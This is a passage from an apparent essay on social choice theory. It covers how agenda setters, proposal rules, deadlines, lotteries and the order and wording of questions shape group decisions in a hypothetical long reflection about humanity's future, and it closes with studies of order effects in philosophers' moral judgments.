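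The earlier example with voters A, B and C shows how much such a setter can achieve. If we add a third question on which all three voters want 0, their ideals become (0, 0, 0), (10, 0, 0) and (5, 9, 0). The default is (5, 3, 0). The setter wants to keep the first two numbers but raise the third to 10.

| Policy | In favour | Setter's distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 0) | (default) | 10.00 |
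| (5, 0.8, 2.8) | A and B | 7.53 |
| (8, 2.5, 4.8) | B and C | 6.02 |
| (5, 4, 7) | A and C | 3.16 |

The voters would unanimously reject any change on the third question if it came up alone. When the setter combines it with two questions on which they disagree, the outcome on the third question moves from 0 to 7 in three votes. These proposals would pass with sincere voting, and the theorem implies that voters who look ahead cannot prevent the setter from eventually getting as close to (5, 3, 10) as the setter likes.

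A setter whose proposals cover only one or two questions therefore has a reason to add another, even one the group has already decided the way the setter wants. In a long reflection, a chair could present population, animals and settlement as parts of a single plan, reasonably arguing that they are connected. A rule that each vote may change only one answer would prevent this.

This also makes a small yolk less reassuring. With real-time proposals and at least three questions, a setter who has enough rounds can reach an ideal far outside the group's range of opinion, even if the voters largely agree. Each step still has to win a majority, so the setter needs more rounds when the yolk is small.

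Side payments have an even stronger effect. Ali and colleagues show that any problem becomes manipulable when the setter can combine policies with transfers of something everybody values. Unless the setter already has everything, some voter has something to lose. The setter can propose to take part of it and share it among everyone else, so that all the other voters gain.

MacAskill's idea of dividing the universe into shares gives a simple case. Suppose each of three delegates holds a third by default, and a setter with no share makes the proposals. In one round, the setter can take one delegate's third with the votes of the other two. In two rounds, the setter can take two delegates' thirds, and in three rounds, all three. At the first of three votes, the delegates know that if they refuse, two of them will lose everything in the remaining two rounds, so the setter can win those two over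 by offering them almost nothing.

A supermajority rule only slows this down. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, the setter needs n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, which is three for a simple majority or two-thirds and ten for 90 per cent. The guarantee fails only if some voter has a veto. So the large supermajority that Ord suggests would protect a reflection much less if the chair could trade in territory or resources than if the members voted only on principles.

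### Deadlines and reopened decisions

All of this depends on a foreseeable last round. There is no time left to amend the setter's final offer, so voters can safely accept a policy that they would refuse if it were only a step towards something worse. This helps the setter.

Suppose the debate in the four-policy example has no last round and stops only when the setter stops proposing changes or the voters reject one. If x became the default, the setter would immediately replace it with w, so a vote for x is now a vote for w. Tomas and Ines prefer y to w, so once y is the default they refuse both x and w. Starting from z, the setter can therefore get nothing better than y, their third choice, whereas with three rounds they would get their first.

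*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) explains the effect with three legislators dividing ten dollars. The first legislator, the setter, makes all the proposals, and the default is (3, 3, 4). If the group can decide only once, the setter proposes (7, 3, 0), and the second legislator, who still gets 3, accepts. If the setter can reopen the decision, the second legislator should refuse, because the setter would next propose (10, 0, 0), and the third legislator, with nothing left to lose, would not object. The second legislator therefore protects the third, and the outcome is (4, 3, 3).

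Diermeier and Fong proved that the power to reopen decisions never benefits the setter, for any number of players and any preferences, as long as the list of policies is finite. The version they published in 2011 reaches the same conclusion. In another of their examples, a setter who can make only one proposal would replace a compromise among three parties with a deal between two. If the setter can propose again, the voters keep the compromise because each fears being left out of a later deal.

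The protection relies on a smallest unit, such as a dollar, and on a setter who does not randomise. Diermeier and Fong note that a setter who randomises proposals can sometimes still reach their ideal, but not if the legislature must first vote on whether to take up a proposal at all. A long reflection could easily adopt that rule.

In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) extended the analysis to continuous policies and several proposers. The possible outcomes form what they call a weakly stable set. When nobody is indifferent and there is one setter, a set is weakly stable if the setter and a majority never both prefer one member to another, but both prefer some member to any given policy outside the set. In the four-policy example, the set consists of w and y. If every voter may make proposals and there is a Condorcet winner, the group always adopts it.

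But open-ended bargaining can be hard to predict. Anesi and Duggan (2016), in *Existence and Indeterminacy of Markovian Equilibria in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, proved that when there are many policy dimensions and the players are patient, a continuum of equilibria lies close to almost any policy that meets a mild condition. The group's choice may then depend on what its members expect one another to do. Without a deadline, the setter is no longer guaranteed success, but the outcome still may not reflect the members' considered views.

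### A reflection with a fixed end and one without

Ali and colleagues find that, with a finite list of policies and no ties, extra rounds never hurt a setter as long as their number is finite, but an endless process is never better for the setter than a single proposal. A setter therefore has a reason to create a deadline where none exists, for instance by declaring a crisis or tying the question to another matter with a set date.

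MacAskill's early picture of a long pause followed by a decision has a natural last round, the decision itself. Ten thousand years of open debate would not protect the participants if one agenda setter controlled the final votes. The date of the last round need not be known from the start. If the group is dividing resources under majority rule, three rounds' notice is enough for the setter to take everything. In other manipulable problems, the setter may need more notice.

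Ord's version has no single end, so it is closer to the open-ended models, but these assume that the group can reverse any decision. Suppose that in the four-policy example the two settlement plans, w and x, are irreversible. A vote for x no longer leads to w, so if the default is y, the setter can now get x with the votes of Ruth and Tomas. If the default is z, Ruth and Ines foresee that accepting y would lead to x, which they both like less than z, so they reject y and the question stays open. The table gives the outcome under each set of rules when everyone looks ahead.

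| Rules | Default z | Default y |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal | y | x |
| Agenda announced in advance | x | w |
| Three proposals, each chosen after the last vote | w | w |
| No last round, every decision reversible | y | y |
| No last round, w and x irreversible | z | x |

An open-ended process thus protects a group best before the group has committed itself to anything. It also makes the power to call a final vote important, because a chair who holds that power can restore the deadline whenever it suits them.

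A convener who wants the reflection to end eventually could end it by lottery, giving each vote the same small chance of being the last and telling nobody which vote is last until that vote is over. Diermeier and Fong model the end of a session this way, and the setter remains constrained as long as the chance is small enough. The lottery leaves one person in charge of proposals. Changing the setter between rounds is a separate remedy with different effects.

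### What happens when the group learns

The participants in a reflection that lasted for centuries would also learn between votes, which these models leave out. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) studies a committee that chooses a policy in every period, sees how it works and revises its opinion. The committee votes according to a preset agenda, so the setter does not react to each vote. The paper proves that if no change of agenda could ever alter the committee's choices, the committee is open to capture by special interests.

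Capture here means only that if a group forces its favourite policy on the committee even once, it can expect the committee to have used that policy at least as often by any later date as it otherwise would have. The agenda is irrelevant only if a Condorcet winner exists at every stage. If the committee would have chosen P but the group makes it try Q, the trial changes opinions only of Q. P still beats every policy other than Q, so the next choice must be P or Q.

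When the agenda does matter, forcing a trial can backfire. In an example with one safe policy and two risky ones, the committee would otherwise try the first risky policy once and then adopt the second permanently. If a group that favours the second makes the committee start with it, the committee tries it once and then chooses the safe policy permanently.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that forcing a trial would be advantageous without showing that anyone has the means to do it. It also assumes that the committee learns nothing about the other policies by trying one. Moral questions are rarely that separate, and a society that gave animals equal weight might well change its mind about future people too. But where the assumption roughly holds, a convener could influence a reflection through its early experiments, even if the order of the votes made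 no difference.

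## Random and rotating proposal rights in theory

The assembly in a long reflection could draw a name before each proposal or give every member a turn, instead of leaving the agenda to one chair. Political scientists call the rule that decides who may make the next proposal a recognition rule. Lotteries and rotations both treat members alike, but in theory they can leave one member with as much power as a permanent chair would have. The outcome depends heavily on how early members learn who will propose next and whether they can reopen a decision.

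### A fair draw with an unequal result

Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) introduced the standard model. Suppose five delegates have to divide the reachable galaxies by majority vote. A lottery picks one of them to propose a division. If three delegates accept it, the bargaining ends. If not, a new lottery picks the next proposer, who may be the same person. Each delegate looks ahead and cares only about their own share. A round of delay multiplies the value of any share by a discount factor δ, which is close to 1 for patient delegates.

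If a proposal fails, bargaining starts again and each delegate expects a share of one-fifth. A delegate will therefore accept δ/5 now. The proposer needs two more votes, so the proposer offers δ/5 to each of two delegates and nothing to the other two. In an assembly with an odd number n of members, the proposer offers δ/n to each of (n − 1)/2 others and keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n). With five patient delegates, the shares are 60, 20, 20, 0 and 0 per cent. With three, the proposer keeps two-thirds, and this share falls towards one-half as the assembly grows.

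Before the draw, each delegate can expect 20 per cent on average, so in that sense the lottery is fair. But the delegates divide the galaxies only once, so good and bad luck cannot even out. The lottery does limit the proposer's power somewhat. A permanent proposer would keep everything, because the other delegates would never get a turn by refusing. Under the lottery, delegates who refuse may get to propose later, so the proposer has to give up 40 per cent of the total.

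The prediction also assumes that delegates act the same way whenever they face the same situation, regardless of what anyone did earlier. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan 2019) points out that without this assumption, five or more patient members who bargain without a deadline could sustain any division. An assembly that rewarded generous proposers and punished greedy ones might therefore do much better than the standard result.

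### A known order favours whoever goes first

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, nobody knows who will propose next until the draw. When Ali, Bernheim and Fan let the members learn this earlier, the proposer's share rises to 100 per cent.

An example from Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, gives the idea, with numbers added here. Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing 100 units by majority vote, and they will propose in that order. If all three proposals fail, Alice gets 30, Bob 40 and Carol 20. In the third round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 30 and keep 70. In the second round, Bob would therefore offer Alice the same 30, keep 70 himself and leave Carol out. Carol can foresee this, so in the first round she has no reason to refuse a proposal that gives Alice all 100. Her strong position at the end makes Bob exclude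 her, and that makes her cheap for Alice. (In the laboratory, first proposers in such three-round games kept less than half on average.)

The general theorem covers any rule that requires q votes out of n, as long as q is less than n. If the members can always identify at least q members who will not propose next, the first proposer takes everything. With five delegates and majority rule, q is three.

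To see why, suppose the first proposer had to give something to a partner, and let x be the larger of the two partners' shares. The proposer chooses the partners who will accept the least, so the two delegates left out must each require at least x. At least three delegates would then hold out for x or more. Since three of the five are certain not to propose next, at least one of them must be among those holding out. She must be waiting for an offer from somebody else, and because a share is worth only δ times as much to her if it comes a round later, some possible proposer in the next round must offer a partner at least x/δ. The same reasoning applies to that proposer, so somebody must offer x/δ² in the round after that, and so on. If δ is 0.9 and x is 1 per cent, the offer would exceed the whole sum after 44 rounds. No proposer can offer that much, so x must be zero.

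A fixed rotation always meets the condition, because everyone knows who is next and can rule out everyone else. A lottery also meets it if the results are published at least one round ahead. An assembly could meet it unintentionally if it names each round's chair a round early and every possible chair would call on only a few allies.

The proposer gets less when delegates know less about who will propose next, though the effect is not proportional. The table applies the paper's formulas to five very patient delegates, assuming that all those whom nobody can rule out as the next proposer are equally likely to propose.

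| Delegates whom everyone can rule out as next proposer | First proposer's average share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

With a fixed rotation, the first proposer takes everything even under a rule requiring 99 votes out of 100. The result also holds when each member would get a decent share if no agreement were reached, provided that there are at least seven members and three rounds, the members are very patient and they decide by simple majority. A dislike of inequality does not prevent it either. A patient member may resent an offer of nothing, but refusing it risks an equally unequal division next time, with no better chance of being the winner.

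An easy remedy is to draw each proposer at the last moment. Kim (2022), in *One Bite at the Apple*, analysed a lottery in which each member may propose at most once, in an order that nobody knows beforehand. Under majority rule the first proposer keeps 1 − δ/2, or half the total if members are patient, whatever the size of the group. This is a little less than in Baron and Ferejohn's model, because a proposer who fails gets no further turns, so the others can expect more. Kim notes that a chair might already hold the complete list of names, drawn in random order. Revealing the names one at a time, rather than all at once, is then enough to cut the first proposer's share from everything to half.

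This is awkward for a convener who wants a transparent process, because publishing the order of speakers well in advance seems like good practice and lets members prepare. Ali, Bernheim and Fan acknowledge that secrecy also makes a procedure easier to corrupt. But a public draw immediately before each proposal would be both open and hard to predict.

### Power at the end of the order

In these models, delegates cannot change a proposal once they accept it. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo studied the opposite rule in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (2006). Under that rule, each accepted proposal becomes the new default and later proposers can replace it until the session ends, so the last proposer has the power.

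Suppose five members each want one project, worth 10 to its sponsor, and every project costs each of the five about 1. The default is to build nothing. If only one member can make a proposal, they need two more votes and get them by adding two other members' projects, so the proposer gains about 7. If instead at least four members propose in turn, in an order everyone knows, the group builds only the last proposer's project. That member gains about 9 and everyone else loses about 1.

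A 2004 version of the paper explains why a majority votes for this. Whatever default the last proposer faces, the final round will produce a package containing that member's own project and at most two others. At least two members can expect to get nothing, so they want total spending to be as low as possible. In the earlier rounds, they and the last proposer form a majority for whatever leads to the cheapest package, which is the last proposer's project alone. Giving more members the right to propose has therefore concentrated power, and everyone except the last proposer would have preferred the group never to meet.

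The original cycle over three futures gives the same result, even though there is nothing to divide. Suppose Ruth, Tomas and Ines each propose once, in an order they all know, with Ruth last. If the default is A or B when her turn comes, she can get A. If it is C, the best she can get is B, because A loses to C. The outcome will therefore be A or B. Ruth and Ines both prefer A, so Ines can secure it by proposing it in her earlier round. The cycle is symmetric across the three delegates, so whoever goes last gets their first choice, whatever the initial default.

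The last proposer can dictate the outcome even when members know little about the order in advance. In a body of 101 members with one project each, where no project costs as much as any two others combined, a lottery might choose the proposers without ever picking the same person twice in a row. If members learn each proposer's name one round early and know by the third-last round when the session will end, the last proposer dictates the outcome with a probability of at least 99 per cent, according to a formula that Bernheim and colleagues derive. If members learn each name only as the round begins, and the session may stop without warning, the last proposer does not necessarily dictate the outcome.

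But when a Condorcet winner exists, the list of policies is finite and there are no ties, Bernheim and colleagues prove that the Condorcet winner prevails if a majority of the members can each make a proposal, whoever goes last. In the earlier example, five delegates want to settle 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 per cent of the galaxies. If the default is 0, a lone setter who wants 100 per cent can get almost 60. If any three of the five may propose, at least one of them will prefer 30 to whatever else the group might choose, and once that delegate proposes 30, no other proposal can defeat it. Rotation thus removes the advantage that a permanent setter gets from an extreme default.

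The best place in the order for a convener's ally therefore depends on whether decisions stay open. A long reflection could include both open and final decisions. Ord's irreversible steps resemble the model in which the first accepted proposal is final, because nobody can undo them. MacAskill's long pause before one major decision is closer to the model that gives one proposer the last word. In either case, a convener who fixes the order of turns, announces it and decides when a vote becomes final could control the outcome without making a proposal.

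### Vetoes and amendments

Unanimity removes the advantage of a known order, because a proposer can no longer leave anyone out. With patient members, a random draw and a fixed rotation then both lead to roughly equal shares. Kim's lottery instead leaves the first proposer with nothing, because that member has used up their only turn while everyone else can wait for theirs. The drawback is that unanimity, like a supermajority rule, gives the default extra protection.

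A compromise that gives vetoes to a few members, such as the great powers that would have to agree to a long reflection in the first place, does not protect the others. Ali, Bernheim and Fan prove that if members can rule out enough people as the next proposer, the first proposer shares nothing with anyone who lacks a veto.

Another possible safeguard is an open rule, which lets members amend a proposal before the vote. In Baron and Ferejohn's version, a second member, drawn at random, either endorses the proposal, which brings it to a vote, or offers an amendment. The proposer doesn't know who will be drawn, and so has to be generous to several members. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, reworked the model and found that Baron and Ferejohn had been too optimistic about both fairness and speed. A member who would amend a proposal may still vote for it once someone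 else has endorsed it, to avoid further delay. Baron and Ferejohn had assumed that such a member would vote against it. The proposer can therefore be generous to only a few potential endorsers and offer the remaining supporters much less.

| 51 very patient members | No amendments | Open amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | 51.0% | 26.9% |
| Members the proposer pays well enough to endorse | – | 7, with 5.4% each |
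| Others the proposer pays to vote in favour | 25, with 2.0% each | 18, with 2.0% each |
| Members who get nothing | 25 | 25 |
| Average delay | none | about 6 rounds |

Open amendment roughly halves the proposer's share, although half of the assembly still gets nothing. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) also observed more equal shares and longer delays in the laboratory. In theory, the delay grows with the square root of the number of members. If 10 billion very patient people bargained under this rule, reaching one decision would take about 100,000 rounds on average. If the members are less patient, the harm from waiting can outweigh the benefit of fairer shares. With 51 members and a discount factor δ of one-half, everyone would do better on average without amendments. Britz and Gersbach suggest leaving the bargaining to a small, representative committee under an open rule, followed by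 a simple yes-or-no vote of the whole body. That might suit a long reflection, although someone would have to choose the committee.

The open rule gives less protection if members know in advance who will be able to amend. The proposer then needs to satisfy only that person, and the two split the total about equally, leaving nothing for anyone else. Ali, Bernheim and Fan propose requiring several members in turn to endorse a proposal before it can come to a vote. If k members must endorse it, the proposer keeps 1/(1 + δk) of the total. If every other member must endorse it, patient members get equal shares. Requiring every other member's endorsement resembles unanimity, except that the final vote still needs only a majority.

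Even this safeguard can fail if amendments must stay close to the original proposal. The US House of Representatives has such a rule, germaneness, which bars amendments that introduce a new subject or change a bill's basic purpose. Ali, Bernheim and Fan model it as a limit on how far an amendment may change the division. If an amendment can shift at most 5 per cent of the total from some members to others, there is an equilibrium in which the first proposer keeps 95 per cent, even though every other member must endorse the proposal.

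A rule that each vote may change only one answer restrains a lone setter, but limiting other members' amendments strengthens the setter by protecting the setter's first proposal. A convener could apply the one-answer limit to new proposals and allow broader amendments, though members might then use amendments to reassemble the packages that the limit was meant to prevent.

### Drawing the order of the options by lot

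An assembly can also use a lottery to set the order of voting on a fixed list of options, instead of to choose a proposer. A proposer picked by lot still decides what to propose. With a fixed list, nobody has that freedom, but whoever wrote the list can still influence each option's odds of winning.

With the three futures in a cycle, a random order gives each a one-in-three chance of winning. Now add D, which is almost the same as C. Under both, humanity stays in the solar system, but D also puts the outer planets off limits. All three delegates rank D immediately below C, so D loses to C but, like C, beats A and loses to B. Suppose the delegates vote sincerely, first between the top two options on the list, then between each winner and the next option. Each of the four options has a one-in-four chance of being last on the list.

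| Introduced last | Survivor of the other three | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, which beats both C and D | A |
| B | C, which beats both A and D | B |
| C | A, B or D, equally likely | C, B or C respectively |
| D | A, B or C, equally likely | D, B or C respectively |

Adding these up gives A three chances in twelve, B five, C three and D one. The chance that humanity stays in the solar system, under either C or D, is still one-third, but B, which nobody has altered, has gained at the expense of A. B beats both versions of staying and A loses to both, so each additional version raises B's chance and lowers A's.

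If the delegates look ahead, D never wins, but B gains even more.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 4/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 | – |
| Four options, sincere voting | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| Four options, voters look ahead | 3/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 | 0 |

A convener who favours B can keep adding versions of C. With ten versions on the list and sincere voting, A's chance falls to one in twelve and B's rises to about 49 per cent. Adding more versions can never raise B's chance above one-half, but the convener has nearly eliminated A without removing it from the list or changing the lottery, and could defend each addition as a way of giving people more choice.

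Other kinds of lottery avoid this problem. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, define clones as options that every voter ranks next to one another, as the delegates do with C and D. They analyse maximal lotteries, a method that uses the size of the majority between every pair of options to set the odds so that no rival option would, on average, win a majority against the option drawn. In the example, the method gives A, B and C a one-third chance each and D none. Adding more clones of C would not change the chances of A and B.

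A simpler method is random dictatorship, which draws one voter and adopts that person's favourite. It also resists clones, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), but it can pass over a Condorcet winner, which a maximal lottery always selects. If Ines again changes her ranking to C, B, A, then B beats both rivals. A maximal lottery picks B for certain, while random dictatorship still gives A and C a one-third chance each.

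Neither method needs an order of votes or an agenda setter, so both remove much procedural power. But they cannot protect an option that never reaches the list. Many people would also object to settling the future of the galaxy by chance, even with fair odds.

### From dividing a sum to disagreeing about values

The predictability theorem concerns shares of a fixed sum, so it would apply fairly directly to some questions in a long reflection. Examples include MacAskill's idea of dividing the universe into ten billion shares and any compromise that assigns regions of space to different moral views.

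Models of how a group divides a sum apply less well to a question such as whether animals count equally. When a group divides a sum, a member who will not propose next may well get nothing if the current proposal fails, so they will accept a small share. A decision about values binds everyone, so a member who agrees with the next proposer can safely wait for that person's turn.

Suppose the delegates choosing among the three futures take turns proposing in a known order, the first accepted proposal is final, and C is the default if all three proposals fail. Working backwards through the six possible orders shows that the delegate who goes first gets their first choice in four of them and their second choice in the other two, so going first is still valuable but no longer guarantees victory. For example, if Tomas goes first, followed by Ines and then Ruth, he settles for C. Ruth would get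 B in the last round, so Ines could get A in the round before, and only C beats A.

The last proposer can keep their power even when some members share values. Bernheim and colleagues extend their result to members who belong to parties, each with one project that all its members want. With seven parties of equal size, the last proposer's party gets its project and the others get nothing if members of at least five parties make proposals or if the last proposer's party also has an earlier turn. The result still requires that the costs fall on everyone and that no party has a majority. Moral camps in a long reflection might resemble these parties if each wanted resources for its own plans.

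A setter's power depends largely on whether the group has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. There is rarely one when the group faces several questions at once, and Ali and colleagues showed that a lone setter can then exploit disagreements of principle as well as disputes over money. Sharing the role should make this harder, since the next setter may want to move the group in a different direction. But a predictable rotation gives a large advantage to members at the start or end of the order, so a convener who draws the order by lot does better to reveal it one turn at a time.

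## The order and wording of moral questions

So far the delegates have been choosing among futures, but in a long reflection they would also have to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether adding happy people makes the world better. Some answers would commit the group to others, so the order of the questions can change the result even if no options form a majority cycle. Order and wording can also change what each person believes.

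### An argument with two premises

Suppose three delegates, Ruth, Tomas and Ines, consider an argument for settling space. Its premises are that adding happy lives is good in itself and that settling space would add happy lives. The conclusion is that settlement is good for that reason, and all three agree that this is true if and only if both premises are true. Ruth accepts both premises. Tomas accepts the first but expects settlers to be miserable. Ines expects settlers to be happy but doesn't think creating happy people is good in itself.

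| | Adding happy lives is good in itself | Settling space would add happy lives | Settlement is good on that ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tomas | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each delegate is consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same pattern in courts, where a majority of judges can find that each part of a legal test is met while a majority thinks the test as a whole fails.

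Suppose the group votes on one question at a time and treats its earlier answers as binding. If it starts with the premises, it accepts both and then has to accept the conclusion, although two of the three delegates reject it. If it starts with the conclusion, it votes no. It then accepts that happy lives are good, and so has to deny that settlement would add happy lives, although two delegates think it would.

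| Question taken last | Happy lives are good | Settlement adds happy lives | Settlement is good on that ground | Whose views these are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is settlement good on that ground? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ruth's |
| Would settlement add happy lives? | Yes | No | No | Tomas's |
| Are happy lives good in themselves? | No | Yes | No | Ines's |

Whichever question comes last gets the answer that the majority opposes, so a convener can choose whose entire set of views the group adopts. The last two rows have the same answer on settlement, but the difference between them still matters because a group that has officially denied that happy lives are good in themselves will carry that answer into later debates on extinction and population, even though most of its members disagree with it.

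Drawing the order by lot gives each row a one-in-three chance. But as with the lottery over similar options, the odds depend on how the convener divides the subject. Suppose the convener splits the premise about settlement into two: settlement would add many lives, which all three delegates accept, and those lives would be happy, which Tomas denies. The group now accepts the conclusion only if it comes last of four questions, so the chance of acceptance falls to one in four. With nine premises that each have majority support, the chance would be one in ten. An opponent of settlement could therefore make the group less likely to accept it by asking for the argument in more careful steps. In one draw in four, the group would also have to deny that settlement would add many lives, even though every delegate accepts this.

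### When order stops mattering

In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004), the political theorist Christian List worked out when the order of questions can change a group's answers. In the model, a group takes questions one by one. If its earlier answers imply an answer to the next question, it adopts that answer, and otherwise it votes. List calls this rule priority to the past. Two orders can lead to opposite answers to a question if and only if the judgements the group would make on each question separately imply both a yes and a no to it.

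The order of votes can override even unanimous opinion. In an example from the working-paper version, List (2002), three ministers consider more spending on education, health and defence. Each increase has the support of two ministers. All three oppose higher taxes and agree that the country can afford two increases without a tax rise but not three. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out a rise and later have to drop the last spending item. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three items and have to raise taxes.

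List proved that if a voting rule of this type treats all participants alike and answers every question, the order of the questions will affect the outcome for some combination of consistent individual views. To avoid this, a group has to give up one of those conditions or hope that such combinations do not arise.

A group that requires unanimity gets the same result whatever the order of the questions, but leaves every disputed question open. A supermajority rule is less strict, and with m linked questions, a threshold above (m − 1)/m prevents contradictory outcomes. That means more than two-thirds for three questions and more than 99 per cent for a hundred. Even then, order can decide whether the group answers a question. Suppose eight of ten participants accept each premise in the settlement argument and six accept both, with a threshold of more than two-thirds. If the group votes on the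 premises first, both pass and the conclusion follows, but if it votes on the conclusion first, the conclusion gets only six votes and the question stays open.

List's most hopeful condition is that the participants can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its answers are as consistent as that person's and the order of the questions does not matter. If Ines came to share Tomas's doubt about the settlers' happiness, the delegates would stand in the order Ruth, Tomas, Ines, and the group would adopt Tomas's views under any agenda. The condition does not require the participants to agree on the answers. It is plausible for a dispute about how cautious to be, but less so for one that mixes population ethics with predictions about life on other planets.

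When order matters, voters as well as conveners can exploit it. If the premises come first, Tomas can block the conclusion by voting against the premise that happy lives are good, even though he accepts it. List showed that under majority voting, if every order gives the same result, no single participant can gain by misstating a view.

All of this assumes that earlier answers bind later ones, as they do for courts that follow precedent and governments that would lose credibility by breaking a promise. A reflection that followed MacAskill's advice to lock in as little as possible could instead accept the majority's latest answer and revise an earlier one. But whoever chose which earlier answer to give up would have the same power as someone who sets the order of the questions.

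A convener might argue that the premises should be taken first because reasons come before conclusions. But in ethics, people often disagree about which claims are the reasons. Ines might be surer that an empty galaxy is no loss than she is of any general principle about happy lives, and she could fairly use that belief to test such principles.

### Leaving a question out

An agenda setter can also get a conclusion adopted without putting it to a vote. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank with a three-member board. Two members expect no inflation, but the chair wants the board to predict it. The chair drops the question about inflation and instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. A different pair of members says yes to each question, and the two answers together commit the board to a forecast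 that most of its members reject. A convener could do the same with the settlement argument by putting only its two premises to a vote and then announcing the conclusion.

Dietrich asked which voting rules would prevent this, assuming that the group's answers must be consistent. Under one standard, adding or removing other questions should never reverse the answer to a question that stays on the agenda. If the group must also adopt any set of views that all its members share, then for some agendas, including any used to rank three or more options, only a dictatorship meets this standard. A stricter standard also protects answers that the group has merely implied, like the bank's forecast. With more than one question, the only rules that meet it are dictatorships and rules whose results don't depend on the votes.

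Dietrich also considered a compromise that protects all explicit answers but protects implied ones only when everybody agrees with them. With three or more questions, this too is possible only under a dictatorship, unless the questions are nested, so that a yes to one always implies a yes to the next. "Should humanity settle at least 60 per cent of the galaxies?", "at least 30 per cent?" and "at least 10 per cent?" are nested, and majority voting works well for them.

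Even here the convener has to keep to questions of that form. Of the five delegates whose ideal shares are 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 per cent, four favour at least 10 per cent and only two favour at least 60, so the group has implied that the right share is at least 10 but below 60. But if the convener asks directly whether the share should lie in that range, only two delegates say yes.

These theorems also assume that each participant would give the same answer to a question whatever else was on the agenda. Dietrich notes that if participants' own judgements shift with the agenda, whoever sets it has more ways to manipulate the result.

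### Order effects within one person

List's model applies to one person as well as to a group. In his example, a man finds it plausible that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that if so, compulsory national service is unjustified. He also finds it plausible that national service reduces youth crime, and that if so, it is justified. He ends up opposing national service if he considers freedom first and supporting it if he considers crime first. His reasoning is valid in both cases, but his starting beliefs cannot all be true.

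Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use this to explain framing effects. They argue that different presentations of a problem lead someone to consider the relevant propositions in different orders, and that the answer changes if the person's initial inclinations contain a hidden inconsistency. A perfectly consistent thinker would not be affected. If they are right, we might expect people with years of practice at finding inconsistencies in moral views to resist framing effects better than others.

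The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this kind of hope in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), comparing philosophers with other academics and with non-academics on three kinds of moral scenario. One was the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. The order in which participants saw the scenarios affected their judgments by a similar amount in all three groups.

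The experiment also asked about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. This would explain why pushing is worse than switching. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the order of two pairs of scenarios worked in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among respondents with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics, they were 62 and 29 per cent. Schwitzgebel interpreted the results to mean that many philosophers had judged the cases partly by their order and then chosen a principle to fit.

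### A larger study and a failed replication

The follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Instead of Push, some saw a Drop case, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. The table gives averages for all participants. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

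| Case | Rating when shown first | Rating when shown second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Ratings of Switch changed most, from slightly good to slightly bad. 24 per cent of participants rated it the same as Push when it came first, and 45 per cent did when it came second. Philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's, and the experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference between the groups on these ratings.

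The wording experiment used a well-known problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one version, a disease is about to kill 800 people, and respondents choose between a programme that would save 200 of them for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32 per cent when they described how many would be saved. The comparison group's figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

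Participants then saw a similar problem in the opposite wording, and their answers moved closer to an even split, narrowing the gap between the two wordings. This may be because people tried to stay consistent with their first answer, much as a group does under priority to the past. If so, a drawback of repeated exposure is that the wording people see first keeps some influence over their later answers.

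Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for anything that made people more resistant to the effects of order and wording. They told half the participants to consider counterarguments and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time on the first trolley case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds, but the effects did not shrink. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the problems, claimed expertise in them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics shifted more than other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance, since only 99 of them were in that comparison.

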